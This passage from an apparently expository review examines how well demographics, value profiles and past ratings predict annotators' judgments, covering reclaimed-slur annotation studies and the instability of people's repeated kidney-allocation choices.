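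They then inserted a layer shared by all members of a group between the two. In the gender version, for example, every woman's predictions pass through the women's layer before reaching her own. They did the same for age, education and sexual orientation, one attribute at a time. Extra layers can improve a model simply by giving it more parameters, so they also trained a control version with the annotators shuffled among the groups and the groups' relative sizes unchanged.

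The table gives some of the macro-averaged F1 scores. These run from 0 to 100 and give "toxic" and "non-toxic" equal weight, even though 70% of the ratings were "toxic".

| Annotators | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of the differences was statistically significant for any attribute. For ages 18 to 24, random groups produced the same one-point gain as the demographic group. Without that control, the gain might have looked like evidence that young people rate alike.

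The model learned from around 17 of each person's ratings before it made a prediction, so the experiment shows only that group labels add little when those ratings are available. The labels might still help predict the ratings of someone who has not yet rated anything. The team also points out that single attributes may be too coarse, and that most of the comments were not about the groups in question. Gay annotators' ratings of homophobic comments, for instance, might well be easier to predict from their orientation.

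### New texts and new people

Two years later, in *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed some of these gaps. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators from five datasets. The annotators had judged how intimate or positive tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were, and how safe the DICES-350 conversations were. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education together, an ID number, or both.

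When the model predicted how annotators in its training data would rate new texts, the four attributes improved its predictions in all five datasets. The annotators' ID numbers improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. When the model predicted the ratings of people who were absent from the training data, the attributes gave almost no advantage over the text alone. If the model had learned how Hispanic women in their forties with degrees rate emails, for example, the attributes should have helped it predict the ratings of another such woman.

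Orlikowski and colleagues found the explanation by separating the familiar annotators into those with a unique combination of attributes and those with a common one. Gains were largest for those with unique combinations, with no consistent gain for the others. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID number does. The model had learned how she rates emails but very little about women like her.

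A developer could easily miss this problem because it appears only when the model is tested on new people. A test on annotators whose ratings were in the training data would show that demographics improve the model's predictions, and the developer might then report that the model had learned what each group thinks.

However, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, using a different kind of model in 2023, found that attributes improved predictions, while IDs made them worse than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues leave open whether the data or the architecture explains the conflict. All the annotators in their five datasets lived in the United States, so they could not test the effect of country, which may divide people more than age or gender does.

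### Describing people by their values

*Value profiles* replace the demographic attributes with a short written description of what a person seems to care about. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, a language model called the encoder reads some of a person's ratings and writes the profile. Someone who rejected jokes about confession and communion but enjoyed the one about the priest's golf might get a profile such as "comfortable with teasing clergy, objects to humour about sacraments". A second model, the decoder, takes the profile and a new scenario and gives a probability for each possible answer. The decoder was trained on half of the annotators and tested on the other half. For each person in the test half, the encoder wrote a profile from some of their ratings and the decoder predicted the rest.

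To compare profiles with demographics, the team measured how much each kind of information $R$ about a person reduces the decoder's prediction error:

$$I(R) = L_{\text{none}} - L_R$$

The error $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the decoder gave to the answer the person chose. $L_{\text{none}}$ is the error of a decoder given no information about the person. For the Catholics and non-Catholics above, $L_{\text{none}}$ is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Giving the decoder each person's religion lowers the error to about 0.673, an improvement of just 3%.

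In the four large datasets, profiles written by the best encoder kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings behind them. Even using every available demographic attribute generally gave only a small, statistically insignificant improvement. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of answers to US opinion polls, where all the demographics together predicted people's answers better than their individual profiles did.

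The comparison somewhat favors profiles, which would be expected to predict better than demographics because they come from the person's own ratings on the same task. Using profiles also requires more data collection, because the developer needs ratings from everyone whose views it wants to predict. The best predictions usually came from using profiles and demographics together, which suggests that demographics contain some information that the profiles miss.

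### Groups made from ratings

A fairer comparison is between two ways of sorting people into a few groups. The team took 100 randomly chosen profiles as candidates and used the decoder to estimate how well each predicted each person's known ratings. An algorithm then looked for the two, four or eight profiles that gave the smallest total error when each person joined the cluster of the profile that fit them best. It replaced one profile at a time until no replacement reduced the error. A new person joins the cluster that best predicts some of their ratings. The test uses their other ratings, so a good result can't come just from fitting the ratings used to assign them.

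The table compares the clusters with the single demographic attribute that predicted ratings best in each dataset.

| Dataset | Best single attribute | Clusters that predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 (chatbot safety) | Country | 2 |
| Kumar (hate speech) | Religiosity | 4 |
| OpinionQA (political and social opinions) | Political ideology | 4 |

In DICES-990, two clusters preserved 60% of the useful information about individuals. One consisted of people with a high tolerance for offensive language and a narrow idea of toxicity, and the other of people who reacted strongly to negativity and possible harm. A division into four clusters cut almost evenly across every demographic group. People did fall into camps, but sorting them by age, gender or country would not have revealed those camps. It is less clear that the camps differ in values, because some people may object to the same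 things as others but set a lower threshold for "unsafe".

In OpinionQA, by contrast, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the encoder had not seen anyone's ideology. The clusters largely matched a label that people already use for themselves, so asking people about their ideology would have given a researcher much of the same information. But "conservative" is an unusual demographic label because people choose it partly to summarize their political opinions, which isn't true of a trait like age. It is therefore not surprising that the label predicts those opinions.

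### The case for more detailed groups

A defender of demographic prediction could reply that these groups are too broad. "Catholic" covers both a Polish farmer and a Brazilian student, but people who share a specific enough description may agree. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren et al., 2026) develops this idea with data from the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, family, happiness and trust in many countries.

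They describe each respondent by 11 attributes: country, sex, age group, marital status, parenthood, education, occupation, sector of work, income, religion and language. They call each combination an archetype. For each of 16 questions, they discard any archetype whose respondents did not all give the same answer. This leaves 56,152 samples from ten countries.

They then trained language models of several sizes to predict the answers. The model receives an archetype and a question, reasons about how each attribute might affect the answer, and picks an option. Training rewards the model when that option matches the recorded answer.

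The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, was right on 48.6% of 6,240 test samples with archetypes that did not appear in training. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, scored 48.5%. The training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.3% to 47.9%, and raised accuracy by 2.8 to 16.2 percentage points in eight countries that the models had not seen. Zhu and colleagues' models thus generalized somewhat to new kinds of people, which the models in *Beyond Demographics* barely did.

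The difference makes sense because the survey asks people about their values directly, covers many countries, and records religion. Some of the attributes are also closely tied to the questions. A person's religion obviously helps predict how important religion is in their life, and their income helps predict whether they are satisfied with their finances. These attributes work much as ideology does in OpinionQA, and there is no reason to expect them to help as much in predicting ratings of how polite an email is.

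Part of the improvement may also be unrelated to demographics, since a model that learned only the most popular answer to each question would become more accurate too. A control with shuffled archetypes, like the one from 2023, would help separate the two effects. Zhu and colleagues did swap high and low incomes while holding the other ten attributes fixed, and found that the trained model changed its answers less often than the original on questions unrelated to money. This is reassuring about one stereotype, but a model that ignored the profile would do even better on this test.

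### Consensus by selection

A more serious problem is that the filter removes all of an archetype's answers to a question if even one member dissents. Each group therefore "has" a view only on questions where the survey happened to record no disagreement among its members.

Whether a survey records any disagreement within an archetype depends heavily on how many respondents match it. Suppose that 60% of the people who match an archetype would say "yes" to a question and 40% would say "no". If the survey reached ten of them, the chance that all ten would agree is only 0.6%. With two people the chance is 52%, and with one, agreement is certain, even though the archetype's real division of opinion is the same.

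Most archetypes seem to contain only one sample. Zhu and colleagues report that only about 32.8% of samples shared their archetype with another. The rest came from people with nobody else in their archetype to disagree with, so they could not fail the filter and make up at least two-thirds of the retained samples. The corpus may be a good source of individual answers with detailed descriptions attached, but it is not good evidence that people who fit those descriptions agree.

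The test set came from the same filtered data, so it excludes cases where survey respondents with identical attributes gave different answers. Even without these cases, the best model was right only 48.6% of the time. Random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, since most questions have four options, so the attributes and the wording of the questions carry some information. But if 11 attributes fixed a person's values, we would expect higher accuracy.

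Zhu and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on data that included the divided archetypes, using the majority's answer as the correct one. It scored 46.5%, compared with 47.9% under the strict filter. The model still gained 2.2 of the 3.6 points without the filter, so most of the improvement does not depend on strict selection for consensus. They infer that the divided archetypes add noise from factors they had not measured. Those factors presumably include differences in values among people with the same religion, income and family situation, which a pluralistic system would need to represent.

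### People who disagree are harder to predict

If demographics predict ratings poorly, one might use only people's past ratings. Models that do this are often called perspectivist because they try to predict each annotator's own rating rather than a single correct label. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, October 2026) documents a weakness in these models by running 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, without demographic information, and examining whose ratings the algorithms got wrong.

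Each annotator's disagreement score measured how often other people gave the same text a different rating. Among annotators in the same dataset, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a normalized squared error 0.025 higher (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 1 to 5, that is an increase of about 0.4 in mean squared error. The result held when any one family of algorithms was left out.

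The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference. This is surprising, since a model should learn more about a person from more examples. But the study is correlational and did not test what happens when the same person supplies more ratings. It also cannot distinguish unusual but consistent views from careless answers, as with the annotators whom no value profile fits.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models could write guidelines that increase agreement. This makes sense when annotators are applying the designers' standard. But when the ratings are meant to show what a community thinks, such guidelines would improve predictions by discouraging people from reporting the views that are hardest to predict. Developers run a similar risk when they fill in missing ratings with a model's guesses. If the four Catholics who found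 every clergy joke offensive had skipped some jokes, a model whose guesses followed the other six's ratings might fill the gaps with "harmless", and the group would look more united than it is.

### Accurate averages, poor guesses

Measured group averages can still be accurate. A researcher who finds that 60% of a sound sample of Catholics would pick the confession joke has learned something true about Catholics, even if religion predicts individual picks badly. Similarly, an insurer can predict quite precisely how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

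A group's average rating can also be accurate when a language model's predictions about the group are wrong. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the predictions of 23 language models with each group's distribution of ratings, rather than with individual ratings, in the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data. The table shows the results for offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. One column gives each group's actual difference from the average of all annotators, and the other shows how much models trained to follow instructions changed their ratings when asked to judge as a member of the group.

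| Group | Actual difference | Models' shift |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive on average, by about a fifth of one step on the five-point scale, but the models exaggerated the difference by half. Women's ratings barely differed from the overall average, yet the models predicted that women would be noticeably more sensitive. When asked to judge as Black annotators, the models gave predictions further from Black annotators' ratings than when they were given no profile. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt triggers a stereotype, and they advise against using it as a substitute for recruiting people from the group. These errors are in the models' predictions and don't cast doubt on the measured averages.

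Even an accurate average may not match any member's rating. In one example from the same data, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment about abortion laws. Both groups had a mean of 0.375, between the second and third points on the scale. Each man chose one of those two points. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. A model that predicted the women's average for every woman would have misjudged all four, though four people are far too few to show how women in general would rate the comment.

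How much this matters depends on the decision. A Catholic newspaper that must choose one joke for all its readers has good reason to care that 60% would prefer the one about confession. A chatbot helping a single Catholic with a speech can ask her which joke she prefers.

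## Reclaimed slurs: when a group's own members disagree

A person's age, gender and ethnicity are poor guides to how they will rate an ordinary email or chatbot reply, but they might matter much more when the text is about the person's own group. Reclaimed slurs, which some of the people they target now use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship, are a good test. An outsider who notices only the word may mistake a friendly post for abuse. Researchers therefore often ask members of the group to judge such posts and treat their ratings as ground truth, but the members may disagree with each other.

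### Why ask the people a slur targets?

Automated filters often mistake a group's own use of reclaimed slurs for harmful speech. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues swapped eight different slurs into each of 109 tweets from people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether the resulting posts would be harmful. They called 15.5% of them harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author did not. Five automated systems of the time, including GPT-3.5, could not make this distinction. Of the members' posts that a system flagged, the annotators considered at most 40% harmful.

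Standpoint theory, which comes from feminist philosophy, offers a general reason to ask the people affected. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, summarize it in three claims:

1. What people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation.
2. A standpoint is a set of concepts, skills and habits of attention that people achieve by reflecting together on a form of oppression and resisting it.
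3. People who have achieved a marginalised group's standpoint often understand the group's circumstances better than others do.

For example, a Black woman in the United States who has this standpoint may recognise "Strong Black Woman" as a harmful stereotype, while another annotator would see only a compliment.

The second claim means that belonging to a group does not by itself give anyone the group's standpoint, and that outsiders can achieve that standpoint if they take part in the group's work. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore warn against treating a demographic attribute as a substitute for a standpoint, and recommend working with community leaders and advocacy groups.

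Some early research selected annotators for their expertise. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2016 study by Waseem in which amateurs wrongly labelled posts as racist or sexist more often than feminist and antiracist activists did. But activists are hard to recruit in large numbers, so Goyal and colleagues used identity as a proxy for expertise. They grouped annotators by self-described identity into what they called specialised pools, and argued that the people whom toxic comments target should determine the ground truth.

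One study compared ratings from an African American pool, an LGBTQ pool and a control pool of people who belonged to neither group. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had chosen two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups. The average differences were small. The odds that the control pool would call a comment an identity attack were 0.91 times those for the LGBTQ pool, so if the LGBTQ pool applied that label 20% of the time, the control pool would apply it about 18.5% of the time. On toxicity, the African American and control pools did not differ significantly.

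Two pools of annotators with similar average ratings can still disagree sharply on particular comments. One comment sarcastically remarked that a man was not "brown enough" to count as a terrorist. All five control annotators called it toxic, but none of the five African American annotators did, presumably because they read it as mocking racism. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity ratings of a specialised pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages were equal.

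Part of this gap is probably noise. If ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the difference between two averages of five ratings would have a standard error of $0.9\sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.57$. The averages of two sets of five people from the same population would then differ by at least a point on about 8% of comments. More importantly, a comparison of pool averages can't show whether the members of each pool agreed with one another.

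### Three slurs, 300 posts

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) looked directly at agreement among members in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They recruited Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators and let each choose whether to work on the n-word, the b-word or the f-word (here, the slur against gay men). They selected 100 posts per slur from about 12,000 posts on X and several existing datasets. Twenty-one people completed the task, and seven gave interviews.

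The annotators answered up to seven questions about each post, such as whether the slur was derogatory and whom it was aimed at. For two of the questions, they judged whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, once supposing the author belonged to the targeted group and once supposing the author was an outsider. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

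| Question | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Overall | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The overall agreement figures match, to within rounding, the averages across all seven questions. These include an optional question about a post's secondary context, on which agreement was near or below zero. On most of the questions about reporting, which matter more to a moderator, agreement was slightly higher than the overall figure but still low.

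Telling annotators to assume that the author was a member made little difference to how much they agreed. Across the three slurs, alpha for the reporting question was 0.18 with a member as author and 0.15 with an outsider. This difference comes entirely from the n-word. For the other two slurs, annotators agreed less about members' posts than about outsiders'.

The negative alpha for outsiders' use of the n-word may be misleading, because alpha can be low even when annotators hardly disagree. Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. The detector gave nearly all the n-word posts fairly high scores, and the share of annotators who would report an outsider's post differed from the post's score by only 0.14 on average. This suggests that most annotators wanted most of the outsiders' posts reported. Both of the n-word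 annotators who gave interviews thought that only members should use the word. The annotators may therefore have shared a rule about outsiders despite the negative alpha. The evidence that they shared a rule about members' own posts is much weaker.

The interviews suggest some reasons for the disagreement. One trans annotator did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as a word for cisgender gay men to reclaim, although the study assigned the slur to LGBTQIA+ people as a whole. Annotators who worked on the b-word said that it was a more open attack on women in several other countries than in the United States, and that younger people were more likely to use it in a reclaimed way. An n-word annotator heard more malice in the spelling that ends in "-er" than in the one that ends in "-a". Interviews with seven volunteers can't show how common these views are, but they do show that careful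 members of a group could disagree for reasons other than a mistake.

### Is membership enough for a gold standard?

Chance and colleagues conclude that community membership alone does not establish a reliable gold standard, a set of answers that developers can treat as correct. A sample of 21 can support this conclusion because even a few members who disagree show that membership does not guarantee agreement.

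Carelessness probably does not explain all of the disagreement. An average of seven people annotated each slur, forming 21 pairs. If careful members had an alpha of 0.8 with one another, which Chance and colleagues describe as high, three of the seven would have to answer at random to bring the group's alpha down to about 0.23, since only six pairs would then consist of two careful people. This would have to happen for all three slurs. But with so few people, the exact alphas could easily have been different, and they do not estimate how far Black people, LGBTQIA+ people or women in general agree.

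The recruitment adds to this uncertainty. Chance and colleagues advertised through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks for people who work in the field. Colleagues with similar educations might agree more than the wider community does, but they might also agree less because the networks are international and some of the annotators spoke English as a second language. A defender of standpoint theory could reply that the study recruited by identity and so missed people with the relevant standpoint. That is possible, although people who join these networks seem more likely than most to have discussed discrimination with other members of their group. The defender would also need a way to identify who has the standpoint before looking at their ratings. Otherwise, a researcher could dismiss any dissenting member as not having achieved it.

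The lack of training is a more serious objection. Chance and colleagues did not train their annotators because they expected them to understand the importance of careful work. Dorn and colleagues, who also recruited through Queer in AI, gave their six annotators a written definition of harm. Two annotators judged each post. They agreed on 83% of posts when they assumed the author was a member of the group and on 69.5% when they assumed the author was an outsider. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 and 0.60 respectively.

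Those kappas look too high for the percentages. The annotators had three possible answers (harmful, not harmful and uncertain), so two people who used them in the same proportions would agree by chance at least a third of the time. An agreement of 83% would then give an ordinary kappa of at most

$$\frac{0.83 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.75$$

The published figures may count near misses as partial agreement, and they may leave out the 88 posts that Dorn and colleagues removed because one annotator had answered "harmful" and the other "not harmful". Even so, agreement on 83% of posts is substantial. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, also reports moderate to high agreement on harmful speech, between its own annotators and crowdsourced ones.

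However, much of the agreement came from Dorn and colleagues' definition of harm. Most of its criteria applied only to outsiders. A member's post counted as harmful only if it caused someone reasonable fear of injury or defended an oppressive system, so an annotator who followed the definition would rate most members' posts as not harmful, whatever they personally thought of the slur. This is close to what Coyne calls extension, where annotators apply the designers' standard to new cases. Similar instructions would probably have raised agreement in Chance and colleagues' study too, but the higher alpha would mainly have shown that the annotators could follow the same rule, not that their communities accepted it.

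Some of the disagreement may have come from missing context rather than different views about slurs. Annotators saw the text of each post without the author's profile or the rest of the conversation. One person took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. Some posts used the b-word for an actual dog or the f-word for a cigarette. Two people with the same values could easily rate a post differently if they imagined different situations. Showing annotators the full conversation would help separate these misunderstandings from real differences in values, but Chance and colleagues did not test this.

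The study also did not include non-members, so it can't show whether members agree more with each other than with outsiders, or whether they spot abuse that outsiders miss. The low alphas among members are a good reason not to treat any one member's answer as the group's, but they don't mean researchers should stop asking members.

### Reminding annotators of their own experience

Perhaps the members would have agreed more if they had drawn more on their experience as members. Annotation is repetitive, and annotators can easily react to the words on the screen without thinking about their own lives. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested a way to change this with 104 annotators. Each was assigned the topic of immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality, and half had direct experience of their topic.

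Sixty of the annotators first read a short story about a public dispute and discussed their own connection to the topic with a chatbot. The system turned the conversation into a first-person account, which they could reread while they worked. The other 44 started rating straight away. Everyone rated ten ambiguous posts for harmfulness on a five-point scale and explained each rating.

The conversation seemed to make people draw on their experience. In a sample of 240 explanations, 51% of those written with the conversation relied on the annotator's own experience, group membership or knowledge of how people talk about the topic, compared with 21% of those written without it. But annotators agreed less with each other after the conversation, with an alpha of 0.066 compared with 0.111, and their ratings were more spread out on 20 of the 30 posts. The conversation also made them somewhat stricter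 overall, with an average harm rating of 3.12 compared with 2.78.

Munir and colleagues created the posts for the study and kept only those that people with direct experience would plausibly interpret differently from others. They warn that the alphas therefore do not estimate the annotators' reliability, and that only the comparison between the two conditions is meaningful. They report the same drop for the posts on religion and gender, but not for those on immigration, which more than half of the annotators rated. The chatbot may also have influenced what people took from their experience.

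Much of the extra disagreement behind the lower alpha was probably between people with similar backgrounds. Each condition included people with and without direct experience. With the conversation, average harm ratings were 0.28 points higher among people with direct experience and 0.40 points higher among the rest, so the gap between the two groups can have changed by only about 0.12 points. A larger change would be expected if each group had its own shared view and the lower alpha came from the groups moving apart. Recruiting people for their direct experience also made no significant difference to the harm ratings.

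*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman et al., 2026) asked thirty annotators to reflect while rating. They judged the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, then highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant, and explained why. The researchers interviewed five of them afterwards.

The relevant part of a person's identity changed with the text. One Black woman tagged her gender when she criticized the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticized the skincare one, which she thought presented darker skin as inferior. Another Black woman, who was unhappy with her skin, said the skincare advertisement made her feel good. The two women would have the same labels in a dataset that recorded only ethnicity and gender, so the dataset would not show why they disagreed.

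Reflection also led some people to reconsider. One annotator had rated the job advertisement "very fair" but later noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude people fluent in two languages. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds without reflecting. Reflection also brought back painful memories for some annotators or made them feel guilty about their advantages, and others wrote as little as possible. Explaining how a slur affects them asks more of members than an ordinary rating does, so developers should expect some to refuse.

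### What should a moderator do?

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement is most useful when a task is complex or uncertain, or requires knowledge that comes from a particular social situation. It is less useful in routine work, so they do not think developers should preserve all of it. They also argue that, contrary to a common assumption, disagreement matters for more than subjective questions, since medical experts often disagree meaningfully about clinical data. One dissenter may know something that everyone else has missed, and a majority vote would discard that knowledge. Anyone who learns that annotators were divided should also be less confident in a system trained on their answers.

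Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend asking annotators for their reasons and letting them respond to one another. This could settle some disputes about slurs quickly. An annotator who explains that a post's British author is talking about cigarettes will probably persuade the others. But a gay man who uses the f-slur with his friends and one who hates hearing it from anyone may fully understand each other's reasons and still disagree about whether a post should stay up.

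A moderator can fairly reply that the post must still either stay up or come down. One of the f-word annotators said in an interview that removing a post might spare one person harm but hurt the people who use the word for their own reasons. The annotator did not know what a better system would look like.

Keeping the individual ratings at least allows the moderator to weigh these harms. Let $p$ be the share of members who object to a post, $h$ the harm to each of them if it stays up, and $c$ the cost to each of the other members if it comes down. If only these members' interests count, removing the post does less harm when

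$$p > \frac{c}{c+h}$$

Suppose three out of seven annotators object, or about 43%. If the two harms are equal, the threshold for removal is 50% and the post should stay. If leaving it up hurts each objector twice as much as removing it would hurt each of the others, the threshold falls to a third and the post should go. A dataset that kept only the majority's answer, "leave it up", would not show how many annotators objected, so no one could tell whether the lower threshold had been met. The moderator is right that someone has to decide, but that does not require discarding the individual ratings first.

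The ratings do not measure $h$ or $c$, though, and how to compare them is a moral question. Seven people are also too few to estimate $p$ precisely. Even if they were a random sample, three objections out of seven would be compatible with anything from about 16% to 75% of the whole group objecting, a range that includes both thresholds.

Platforms can avoid some of these decisions by letting users choose what they see. Chance and colleagues discuss this option but cite an earlier study in which a participant objected to a switch for filtering out the n-word. Such a switch is a particular problem for African American users who use the word in a reclaimed way, because a filter that ignores context hides their posts along with every other post that contains it.

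## Kidney allocation: the same person, the same scenario, a different answer

The slur studies compared different people's answers to the same post. One person's answers may also vary: an annotator who wants a post removed on Monday might want to keep it on Thursday. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to ask the same person the same question again. Two detailed experiments did this by asking which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Researchers have proposed tuning allocation software to answers like these, so it matters whether they last longer than a few days.

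### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two studies in which annotators judged 60 pairs of hypothetical patients in each of up to ten sessions. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The team randomly varied which patient appeared on the left and the order of the details so that people would not recognise the repeated pairs. It analysed answers from the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

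In scenarios where nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. In the four scenarios that divided people, they departed from their usual answer 10 to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six scenarios.

Accidental selections don't explain this. In the second study, a window asked annotators to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either. On that study's three divisive scenarios, annotators took a median of eight seconds when they departed from their usual answer and six seconds when they gave it.

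Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. In the second study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of possible pairs of patients, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and were therefore less noisy. One session's answers are too few to estimate a model precisely. Even when the team simulated annotators who followed fixed rules without exception, two models of the same annotator made the same prediction only 88.6% of the time.

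### Six scenarios, shown again and again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with many more people. They invited 1,410 people to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three. This was a third of the people who passed the checks. If people who keep coming back are more conscientious than those who drop out, people in the whole pool would change their answers more often than the results suggest.

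Each session had 60 comparisons. The patients differed in up to eight respects:

- child dependents
- years of life they would gain
- years on the waiting list
- hours they could work afterwards
- past drinking
- past violent crimes
- weight
- the chance that their body would reject the kidney

Six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session, so someone who finished three sessions saw each of them six times.

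The team built these six scenarios to vary in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In one of these, Patient A was obese and had no children, while Patient B was of normal weight and had three children, but had two convictions for violent crimes and used to have a drink a day. In the last two scenarios, four features favoured each patient.

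Keswani and colleagues call the patient whom a person chose at least half the time the dominant response. The response stability of person $i$ on scenario $S$ is

$$RS(S;i) = \frac{\text{number of times } i \text{ chose the dominant response to } S}{\text{number of times } i \text{ saw } S}$$

An annotator who picked Patient A five times out of six has a response stability of 5/6, or 0.83. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 0.66, because six tosses usually don't split three and three. Random answering therefore produces an average instability of about 34%, so an instability of 20% is closer to random than the 50% maximum suggests.

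On average, people gave something other than their most frequent answer 6 to 20% of the times they saw a scenario, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent on the two scenarios with seven features against one.

### Why close calls flip

The number of trade-offs is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a trade-off is easy for someone who cares about only one side of it. Keswani and colleagues therefore estimated how hard each scenario was for each person. They used the person's answers to the scenarios that did not repeat to work out how much weight the person gave each feature, then added up the weights to score each patient. They treated a choice as harder when the two patients' scores were closer. People's answers were less stable on scenarios that were harder for them by this measure. Their answers were also less stable if they drew on more features, and slightly less stable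 if they took longer to answer.

Keswani and colleagues take these links to show that instability is not just random noise, since it varies with how people deliberate. But noise would also produce the link between instability and difficulty. They estimated the weights with essentially the same choice model that RLHF uses. In that model, a person picks A 95% of the time if A's score is 3 points higher than B's, but only 62% of the time if it is half a point higher. Someone whose standards never change would thus often reverse a close call and rarely reverse an easy one. The results rule out noise that affects every scenario equally, but they are compatible with fixed values and random errors that mostly change close calls.

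Ratings of chatbot replies may change at least as much. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% (17 of 29) of those where they had first called one reply only slightly better. Moving to "about the same" counted as a change. The team therefore tested its models only on comparisons in which one reply had seemed much better. This makes the test less noisy but leaves out the close comparisons, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult scenarios are the most informative about where a person draws the line.

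### When the model of a person changes

To test whether someone had begun to weigh the features differently in general, which repeated scenarios can't show, Keswani and colleagues measured model stability. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, used the models to predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated how often a person's models from two sessions agreed, with a correction for chance like the one in Cohen's kappa.

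Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a rank correlation of −0.12). Noise that stayed the same from day to day would not make agreement depend on the gap between sessions, so this is some evidence of real drift, but it is weak, and the study covered days rather than months.

The team then split people at the median on each measure. Most were either stable on both (147 people) or unstable on both (153). A separate neural network for each person, trained on 80% of their answers and tested on the rest, had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers had a gap of 5 points, but it predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did.

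Some of these errors are unavoidable. If a person reverses one answer in five at random, even a perfect model of their preferences would get 20% of the answers wrong. But random reversals would not make a model less accurate over time, and for the people who were unstable on both measures, networks trained on one session usually did become less accurate over the later ones. Keswani and colleagues also report that these people's feature weights shifted more and more across sessions, but this finding is less informative than it sounds because their measure is a running total of changes, which would rise even if every change were an error in estimating the weights.

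### A change of mind or a passing mood?

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should take account of legitimate changes in an annotator's answers and ignore morally arbitrary ones. They call a change legitimate when, for example, the annotator decides after some thought that a patient's criminal record should not count against them. Changes due to fatigue or wandering attention are morally arbitrary, such as when a tired annotator looks only at how many children each patient has.

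Choices alone rarely show which kind of change has taken place. The people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been saving effort, which would make their early answers the better guide, or practice may have taught them what they cared about, which would favor their later answers.

The order of the answers helps only a little in telling a change of mind from random wavering. If an annotator sees a scenario six times and picks A, A, A and then B, B, B, either could be the cause. Three As and three Bs can come in 20 orders, and two of them have a single switch, so a person who wavered at random and ended up with three of each would have a 10% chance of producing that pattern. With hundreds of annotators and six scenarios, some single switches will be accidents. Even a real switch between two sessions could come from reflection or from a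 bad night's sleep.

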